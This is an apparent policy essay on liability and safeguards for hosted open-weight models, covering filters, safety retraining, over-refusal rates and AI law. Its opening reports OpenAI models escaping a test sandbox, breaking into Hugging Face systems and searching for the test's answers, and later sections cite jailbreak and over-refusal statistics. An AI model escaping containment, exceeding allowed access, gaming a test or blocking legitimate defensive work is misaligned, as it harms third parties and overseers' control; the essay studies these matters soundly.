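In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its security staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first used leading models through commercial APIs, but the log contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

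The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and used it to do in hours what would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left the company.

Days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. During an internal test of hacking ability, the models had escaped their restricted environment and searched Hugging Face's database for the test's solutions. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and left off the classifiers it uses on its public service.

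By Anthropic's own standards, blocking the log analysis was a mistake. Anthropic's description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards lists log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to study it among the harmless uses that the classifiers should allow. Anthropic attributes any blocking of such work to the safety margin.

Many commentators treated the incident as evidence that safeguards had become too strict. In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng argues that guardrails prevented closed models from helping the defenders, while an open model did help. He still wants models to refuse clearly criminal requests, but would put more emphasis on responsible use than on making the tool itself safe. In AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik argues that defenders are at a disadvantage if safeguards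 restrict them while attackers can use other capable models.

Others saw it as a reason to check who the customer is. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted in the same article, argued that American companies should control who gets which abilities instead of removing safeguards or refusing everyone. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

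These two readings are compatible, but the case for verified access is more useful to a host. Ng is right that the filters hurt the defenders, but the attack is weak evidence against safeguards because the attacking models were running without their usual ones. Verified access would have solved the defenders' problem only if OpenAI had approved Hugging Face before the attack began, and it did so afterwards. A host therefore needs to check security teams in advance and have a quick way to approve a customer in an emergency.

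GLM-5.2 was useful partly because it ran without a host's filter. If all its hosts added strict cyber filters to make up for weak training, a defender who rented the model would face the same block. Not everyone can run it privately, since it has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026).

### Adding the missing training

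A host with the weights can also retrain the model before serving it. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) retrained five smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. They had noticed that R1 often mentions a risk in its reasoning and then answers anyway, which suggested that it needed clearer instructions more than new knowledge.

They gave R1 harmful requests with an instruction to refuse whenever it found a clear risk. They kept 15,000 responses that ended in an explicit refusal, 10,000 of them to plain requests and 5,000 to jailbreaks. They then fine-tuned the smaller models with a single pass over these responses, including the reasoning. Training on R1's own style of reasoning was meant to prevent the loss of ability that often follows training on short, standard refusals.

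Retraining made the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, much safer on StrongREJECT, a test that scores harmful compliance from 0 to 1. Its score fell from 0.25 to 0.00 on plain requests, from 0.73 to 0.27 under one kind of jailbreak, and from 0.61 to 0.10 under another. The gain was smaller on harmful prompts that real people had sent to ChatGPT, where the rate of full compliance fell from 49.8% to 31.8%. The model's average on four maths, science and coding tests fell by about one point, mostly because of a test with only 30 questions.

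Retraining also made all five models refuse more harmless requests. The table gives full refusals on XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words.

| Model size (parameters) | Harmful prompts refused, before | Harmful prompts refused, after | Harmless prompts refused, before | Harmless prompts refused, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 35.5% | 85.5% | 18.0% | 72.0% |
| 7 billion | 35.5% | 98.0% | 8.4% | 88.8% |
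| 8 billion | 24.5% | 87.0% | 6.8% | 35.6% |
| 14 billion | 24.5% | 87.0% | 4.8% | 23.6% |
| 32 billion | 26.5% | 81.0% | 4.8% | 18.8% |

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the increase "slight", which is hard to accept when one model refuses 89% of harmless prompts. XSTest is deliberately difficult, so these models would refuse less in ordinary use, but a host's filter might well block fewer legitimate requests. The researchers suggest that the increase came from a lack of harmless requests in the training data, which a later version could correct. With an earlier method, SafeChain, the 8-billion-parameter model refused only 0.4% of the harmless prompts but also only 25% of the harmful ones, about the same as before.

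*Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft retrained the full-size R1 on 110,000 public examples about safety and refusals, and about 350,000 examples on subjects that R1 avoided or answered with Chinese government positions. The retrained model, MAI-DS-R1, responded to 99.3% of prompts on those subjects. A filter could not have done this, because it can't supply answers that the model doesn't give.

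Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* reports that, after retraining, the rate of harmful answers to 320 HarmBench requests fell from 44.1% to 20.9%, while general knowledge, maths and coding scores were about the same or better.

| HarmBench category | R1 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 75.0% | 26.3% |
| Cybercrime | 51.9% | 38.5% |
| Misinformation | 50.0% | 31.5% |
| Chemical and biological | 35.7% | 14.3% |
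| Other illegal activities | 18.9% | 1.9% |

About half of the overall improvement came from copyright, where the retrained model stopped writing out song lyrics and offered a summary instead. Outside copyright, harmful answers fell from about 34% to 19%. The model improved least on cybercrime, which Microsoft's standard content filters do not specifically cover.

Hassan and colleagues also published sample answers. When asked which cars are easy to steal and how, MAI-DS-R1 declined to give instructions but explained which older cars lack modern protection and recommended steering locks and trackers. A guardrail that only blocks requests cannot give such an answer. But MAI-DS-R1's answer also mentioned some of the tools thieves use, so an informative refusal can still let some harmful detail through. Microsoft reports no test of how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful.

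Retraining by a third party does not always make a model safer. The AI search company Perplexity released R1-1776, another version of R1 retrained to answer political questions. In Microsoft's test, it gave harmful answers to 48.1% of requests, slightly more than the original R1.

### Comparing filters with retraining

| | Filter around the model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | DeepSeek's filter let through 5% of R1's harmful answers to stored jailbreaks | RealSafe-R1's largest model kept 16% to 37% of its earlier harm score under two jailbreak methods |
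| Speed of repair | Anthropic replaced a classifier in 18 days | Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 about three months after R1 |
| Cost | Computing for every request the filter checks | Training for every new model |
| Downloaded copies | No protection | Protection if the user chooses the retrained version |
| Removal | The host can switch it off, and a download leaves it behind | Further training can remove it |

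The filter has the better robustness figures, but they come from different tests. One of the jailbreak methods used on RealSafe-R1 revises its prompt after each failure, while nobody revised the attacks on DeepSeek's filter. On HarmBench, about 16% of R1's harmful answers remained with DeepSeek's filter and about 47% remained after Microsoft's retraining, but different judges scored the two.

Repairing a filter is quicker than retraining a model, and the host can keep the filter when it replaces the model, whereas retraining has to be repeated for each new model. OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* notes that no provider on the marketplace has served Microsoft's version since 12 December 2025, eight months after its release. Fine-tuning on 15,000 examples is cheap by the standards of AI development, but testing the result and serving a separate version add to the cost, and the model may be out of date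 within a year.

Both teams published their retrained weights, so a hospital or small company that wants a safer model can run its own copy and get protection that a host's filter wouldn't give it. But anyone looking for harmful answers can still download the original R1.

Filtering and retraining can also be used together. Microsoft's Foundry platform put its default content filters in front of MAI-DS-R1, and Microsoft advised others who deployed the model to add filtering and monitoring because it might still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. But Microsoft published no scores for the retrained model with those filters on, and the RealSafe-R1 experiments did not include a filter. In the nearest published test, Anthropic added two classifiers to a trained model and cut the share of attacks that succeeded from about 14% to 0.5%.

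Over-blocking can add up when a host combines safeguards. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a model with no added safeguards refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. With a guard model in front, 26 of the 100 went unanswered, and combinations of safeguards blocked more. A standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse, the easiest remedy to add, raised refusals to 39 of the 100, and to 86% on harmless prompts from OR-Bench.

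The combined rate of wrongly blocked requests can stay low if the model and the filter are both well calibrated. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, and Llama Guard blocked 2.2% of a sample from the same benchmark, so together they would stop about 3% at most if the samples are comparable. A host that retrains a model should therefore also train it on harmless requests that sound dangerous, then loosen the filter as the model's refusals improve.

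## Who should carry the remaining risk

Even a careful host will let some harmful answers through, and someone then has to fix the cause and be accountable to the people harmed. Developers pass most of this responsibility to hosts, who pass it to application builders and users. European and American AI laws require little of a host that serves an unmodified model. The host should carry more of the risk than it does now, at least for severe harms on its own service, because it controls the guardrail and receives all the traffic. The developer should be responsible for its decision to publish the weights, which nobody can reverse.

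### Advice and contract terms

DeepSeek advises anyone who builds a service on R1 to run a filter comparable to its own. OpenAI similarly warns in the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models (2025) that some developers and businesses will need extra safeguards to match the protection in OpenAI's own products. Both companies released these weights under permissive licences that do not require such safeguards.

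Hosts give customers similar advice. When AWS began offering R1 as a fully managed service, it "strongly" recommended that customers add its guardrails, according to Campus Technology's *AWS Offers DeepSeek-R1 as Fully Managed Serverless Model, Recommends Guardrails*. Microsoft instead turns filters on by default and lets customers adjust them, so customers who change nothing still get some protection.

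Terms of service pass much of the remaining responsibility to the user. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examines the terms of several AI providers and coding tools. GitHub makes Copilot users fully responsible for the code it suggests. Cursor's terms require users to defend the company against claims arising from unauthorised use or violations of the law. OpenAI gives users ownership of the output and tells them to check that it is accurate and suitable.

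Terms like these can settle who pays when only a company and its customer are involved. But a hospital whose files a criminal has encrypted never agreed to them, and a user's promise to cover losses is worth only as much as the user can pay.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this to mean that when a developer uploads a model to someone else's online repository, the developer, not the repository's owner, is the provider. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The guidelines do not discuss companies that rent out access to an unmodified open-weight model, but the developer is probably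 still the provider, because it has already placed the model on the market by publishing it.

The provider's basic duties are mostly paperwork, and none of them requires a model to refuse any request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of free and open-source models can be exempt from all of these duties except the copyright policy and the training summary. They can sell access to the model without losing the exemption, as long as the weights remain freely available.

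Safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", and the open-source exemption does not cover those. Their providers must test the models against attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). A common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

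where active parameters are those the model uses for each token. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, which has the same base model as R1. The estimate is therefore about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third of the threshold.

The Commission can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk. Unless the Commission designates R1, DeepSeek's main duties for the model are probably the copyright policy and the training summary. DeepSeek has until August 2027 to comply because it released R1 before August 2025. The Act's rules for models may therefore impose no safety duties for R1, despite its weak safety training. Larger and newer open-weight models may well exceed the systemic-risk threshold.

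A host can become the provider if it modifies the model enough, which the Commission roughly defines as using more than a third of the original training compute. Since compute rises with the amount of training data, a host would have to train the model on about a third as much data as the developer did. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, as the Llama 2 experiment described earlier showed.

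On that test alone, a company such as Abliteration.ai, which sells models with their refusals removed, would not count as a provider. But the test is only indicative of whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the Commission could argue that removing the refusals from a systemic-risk model has that effect. One benefit of the high threshold is that a host can retrain a model to be safer without taking on the duties of a provider.

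A company can also become the model's provider if the developer has clearly excluded the EU and the company builds the model into an AI system that it sells there. Even when the developer remains the model's provider, a host that sells a finished chatbot has separate duties as the provider of an AI system. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists a new ban, effective from December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Parliament approved the amending law (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). Because the ban covers AI systems, its effect on a host probably depends on whether the host sells a finished tool or only access to a model.

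The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to recall a model. A recall would have limited effect on an open-weight model, since copies would remain in circulation. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

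*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI for offensive hacking, argues that the Act's list of roles has no clear place for some of the people who turn an open model into a dangerous system. They are not the model's provider, and they might not deploy anything the Act regulates.

### Chinese and American rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, regulate the service instead of the model. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to serve the public in mainland China, including through an API, whether or not they built the model. A host that finds illegal content has to stop it, correct the cause and report the content to the authorities. It also has to act against users who break the law. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment as well.

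These rules may be one reason DeepSeek filters its own service but does not include a filter with its weights. The Measures do not cover services offered only abroad, so they do little to protect people elsewhere who use Chinese models. They also require hosts to censor political content, which is a reason for other countries to define any similar duty narrowly.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, and all of them must report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also regulates developers of frontier models. Another California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide. The operator is whoever offers the chatbot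 to users, usually the application builder.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What a host of an unmodified model owes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | The developer that places the model on the EU market | Probably nothing, unless the developer excluded the EU and the host sells a finished AI system there |
| China's Interim Measures | Anyone who serves the public in mainland China | Action against illegal content and users; sometimes a security assessment |
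| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Nothing |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Nothing, unless it operates the chatbot |

The table covers only laws written for AI. A host could still face an ordinary negligence claim or criminal charges, and the Commission's guidelines do not address liability. But as Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training*, the compute thresholds in European and American rules are all based on training, and none creates a duty for the stage when a model is answering requests, which is when a host's guardrails operate.

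### The case for the developer

The argument for holding the developer responsible has three premises:

1. The developer knows the model better than anyone else.
2. It can fix a weakness once, for everyone who uses the model.
3. It chose to publish the weights, which created a risk that others now have to manage.

The premise about knowledge is only partly true. A developer knows how it trained its model, but outside testers have often been the ones to report how easily the model's refusals fail. This is not a strong objection, because a developer that had to answer for such failures would have more reason to look for them.

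A developer can repair a model for all its users only until the weights are public. After that, a better version protects only the people who switch to it, so a developer's duties should apply mostly before release. It makes sense to test the model without its refusals at that stage, because anyone will be able to remove them later. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is a useful precedent. The company trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that this version did not reach OpenAI's own threshold for high risk.

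The objection to the third premise is that one developer's restraint may achieve little. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall that restricting American developers would probably not stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable models. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Stoica was discussing access restrictions, not liability for harm, but heavy enough liability could also stop a university or small company from publishing a model.

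His objection is strongest when a similar model is already available, because one more release then adds little risk. It is weaker for the first open model with a dangerous new ability. *Beyond the Binary* recommends staged release for such cases, with only researchers whose identity the developer has checked able to download the model at first. Under the EU guidelines, a developer can verify users and keep the open-source exemption, but loses it by limiting the model to research. That conflict may not matter much in practice, because the models that most need a staged release will often count as systemic risks, which makes them ineligible for the exemption anyway.

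A developer's licence could also require hosts to run guardrails. *Beyond the Binary* expresses doubt about licences, citing reports that people used Meta's models for military purposes despite an explicit ban. But a commercial host is easier to hold to a licence than an anonymous user, since it advertises the models it serves and has a business to lose. The EU guidelines accept proportionate safety terms in an open-source licence, but it is unclear whether a general duty to run guardrails would qualify.

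### The case for the host

Several writers on AI liability argue that responsibility should depend on control. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act for customers on other companies' websites, would assign responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control the risk. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* cites similar work by Cobbe, Veale and Singh, who consider an actor's actual control rather than the terms of its contracts.

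The host has most of that control on its own service. It receives every request and response, and it can change a guardrail within days or weeks. It also earns money from the traffic, including the harmful part, and can use that money to pay for safeguards. A person in the US who is harmed by a Chinese model on an American service would probably find it easier to sue the host than the developer.

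Hosts already add safeguards that a model's developer did not provide. Ansari describes how Google's Vertex AI platform screens images sent to Anthropic's models for child sexual abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filters. For some of Anthropic's most capable models, Google also keeps prompts and responses for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's retention rules. A host could apply the same safeguards to an open-weight model whose developer supplies no filters.

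Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that builds open-source software into a product must check that software and is responsible for the security of the whole product. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* uses this rule to argue that the duty to assess a system can't belong to the model's developer alone. Hosting platforms rent out models rather than sell products, but like these manufacturers, they make money from a component that somebody else gave away.

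A host often lacks the context to tell a security tester from a criminal. To get more, it would have to read more of what people write, and Ansari considers monitoring individual queries legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. This is a good reason not to hold a host responsible for every ambiguous request, but it matters much less when a customer asks how to make a nerve agent, because few could have a good reason to ask.

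Another objection is that liability could make hosts too cautious. If a host has to pay for harmful answers but not for the legitimate work it blocks, it will choose a strict filter. Any rule for hosts therefore needs to limit how much legitimate work they block as well as how many harmful answers they let through.

Competition is a more serious problem. Suppose ten hosts serve the same model, which answers every harmful request, and each host receives ten of 100 such requests. Nine hosts adopt a guardrail that misses 10% of them, while the tenth has none. If nobody switches hosts, 19 requests get a harmful answer, nine through the guarded hosts and ten through the unguarded one. If users resend half of the 81 blocked requests to the tenth host, the total rises to about 60. If they resend all 81, every request gets a harmful answer and the guardrails have only delayed some of them.

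The careful hosts would also lose legitimate customers who found the filters annoying. Voluntary standards are therefore likely to be weakest for the users who matter most. A minimum standard for all ten hosts would cut the total to 10, although some of the blocked users would then run their own copies.

### Application builders and users

The application builder knows what the product is for. A company that sells a homework assistant can block requests for malware without upsetting its customers, while a general host has to allow for security firms with legitimate reasons to make such requests. The builder can also limit the tools an agent may use and check who its users are. These are good reasons to make the builder responsible for the risks specific to its product.

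The main objection is that many builders can't do this work well. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists that Columbia University and Mozilla held. They found that builders face duplicated safety tools that often don't work together. The problem is worse with open models, because most closed models sold through an API come with some filters. Risks and uses also change faster than builders can update their safeguards.

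François and colleagues also argue that safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model. The same weights can be fairly harmless in a chat window but dangerous in an agent that can run code on a company's network. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, made a similar point to Hall, mentioning the agent's permissions and the isolated environment it runs in. If safety depends on all these parts, no single company can guarantee it, and each should answer for the part it controls.

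This is a sound argument for sharing responsibility, but it does not excuse a developer that releases a weakly trained model. François and colleagues themselves call the safety of the base model "crucial". Several of them work for companies that publish or distribute open models, such as Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, and those companies benefit if others have to supply the safeguards. Sharing responsibility also creates a risk that nobody will act, unless a law or contract lists who has to do what.

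A user who sets out to cause harm deserves most of the blame, and criminal law already covers many of the acts they might commit. Holding users responsible is also consistent with Andrew Ng's view that policy should focus on responsible use. But police may be unable to identify the user, or the user may live in another country or have no money to compensate victims. Punishment also can't undo a serious attack.

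In some harmful exchanges, the user is not to blame. A person who asks a chatbot about self-harm is the one in danger, and a person harmed by an instruction planted in an email may have asked only for a summary of it. In these cases, terms that make the user responsible put the loss on the person least able to prevent it.

### When a host does not cooperate

Giving hosts a duty does not ensure they carry it out. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model while it is in use, including output filters, identity checks and usage limits. Fifteen rely on technology that large commercial providers already use in production. Ansari rated each one against uncooperative developers, deployers (which include hosts), users and people who fine-tune models, with low, medium or high resources.

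| Resources of the uncooperative deployer | Which measures are rated adequate |
|---|---|
| Low | One identity check, one form of cryptographic signing and all seven enforcement measures, including output filters |
| Medium | Cryptographic signing of tool calls, and hardware attestation |
| High, such as a state | None |

Output filters fail at the medium level because a company that runs its own servers can turn them off. The two measures that still work are signing and hardware attestation, neither of which blocks anything. Signing lets people detect changes to the record of an agent's actions. Hardware attestation uses a protected part of a chip to prove which model and code are running. In principle, a host could use attestation to prove that its guardrail was switched on, but not how good the guardrail was. None of the four providers in the study offers attestation for ordinary model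 requests.

For well-resourced deployers such as states, Ansari rates 17 of the 20 measures inadequate and three partly effective. One of the three is rate limiting, because Ansari argues that a deployer still needs a commercial platform to operate at large scale. That argument is doubtful for an open-weight model, because a state with its own data centre could run the model without the platform.

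The ratings are also one person's judgement. A second rater checked how ready seven of the measures were for use and agreed exactly on five, but did not check the ratings of how well measures work against uncooperative deployers. The broad conclusion does not depend much on individual ratings, since anyone who controls the servers and the software can remove a filter.

Ansari finds that fine-tuning is less of a threat to a host's own safeguards than to those trained into the model. It can remove refusals from the weights, but a separate classifier, account limit or suspension stays in place unless the person fine-tuning the model also controls the platform. This favours putting duties on hosts that accept customers' fine-tuned models, because their guardrails may be the only safeguards left.

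A law for hosts would therefore work best on established companies, which have customers, assets and a reputation to protect. It would do little about hosts set up to serve criminals or people who run their own copies. In those cases, Ansari would rely on controls on chips. Regulators also need a way to check a host's claims, for example by buying access as an ordinary customer and sending test requests the host has not seen.

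### Duties that hosts and developers could share

*Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) argues that duties on developers should not replace authority further down the chain. It proposes that regulations separately specify who may release a dangerous capability, who may authorise a particular action, and what evidence must remain afterwards. For open-weight models, regulations could set minimum duties for hosts and other duties for developers and for customers who want fewer restrictions.

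Under a minimum rule for severe harms, every host would block a short list of content, such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for chemical or biological weapons, and customers could not turn the block off. Ansari includes output filtering and identity checks among the seven measures that a national regulator could require now. But the four large providers in the study build their filters so differently that one technical rule would not suit them all. The rule should instead cap how often filters miss banned content and how often they block acceptable content.

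Chinese regulators have tried a two-sided rule of this kind. Under TC260-003, a technical standard from 2024, services are expected to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that call for refusal, and no more than 5% of a sample that they should answer. Many of the questions to refuse are political, so the two-sided test is a better model for other countries than the choice of questions.

Few openly oppose a short list. Even Ng and Abliteration.ai, who object to broad refusals, accept some limits of this kind. The harder dispute is over cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders can make the same request. François and colleagues favour decentralised safeguards that reflect different cultures and languages, so they might object to a long official list, but a short one would leave most decisions to builders.

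**Published results with the guardrail on and off.** A host would send the same harmful requests to each model with and without its guardrail, then publish how often each setup gave a harmful answer and what share of harmless requests the guardrail blocked. DeepSeek has already done most of this for R1 and V3. If the guardrail misses 5% of harmful answers, the host would need about 450 harmful answers from the unguarded model to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. Getting that many from a model that complies with 30% of harmful requests would take about 1,500 requests.

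François and colleagues support transparency and auditing in general. Builders would gain the most, because they can't easily compare hosts now. Hosts might object that the figures would direct attackers to the weakest service. Publishing results for broad categories, after the host has had time to fix the worst gaps, would reduce that risk. Some hosts' terms also restrict adversarial testing, so an independent check would need an exception for approved testers.

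A customer who wanted weaker filters would have to prove its identity, describe the work and accept logging. The permission would expire unless renewed. Microsoft's approval process for turning off harm filters and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme already work partly this way. After the July attack, Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted model on their own servers for work that hosts refuse, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

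Researchers without a large employer have reason to worry about this arrangement. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to people who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. A fair system would therefore need published criteria, reasons for each refusal and a way to appeal. *Delegation Rights* similarly proposes that websites give logged technical reasons when they turn away certified AI agents. The customer should take on more responsibility once the host relaxes its filters, while the host remains responsible for having checked the customer properly.

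**Testing and disclosure by developers.** Before releasing a capable model, a developer would test it without its refusals and publish harmful compliance rates for each subject. Hosts could then set stricter filters where the model is weakest, such as biology for GLM-5.2. The EU's open-source exemption frees developers from preparing documentation for companies that build on their models, which would give hosts some of the information they need. But to qualify, developers already have to publish the model's capabilities and limitations, and the Commission could ask them to include refusal rates. Developers may object to the cost, and Stoica's argument about foreign competitors would apply if the requirements delayed releases for long.

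Hosts would report serious failures to a public body so that others could fix the same weakness. Ansari suggests learning from aviation, where investigators are independent and reporting is separate from liability, because companies hide mistakes if every report can be used against them. Victims could still sue, but would have to rely on other evidence.

*Delegation Rights* suggests that high-risk providers of AI agents should carry insurance or post a bond, which is money set aside for claims. If hosts had to do the same, there would be money to compensate victims, and insurers would have a reason to charge less to hosts with well-tested guardrails. The cost would fall hardest on small hosts and could drive customers to AWS and Microsoft, so the required amount should depend on how much traffic a host handles and how capable its models are.
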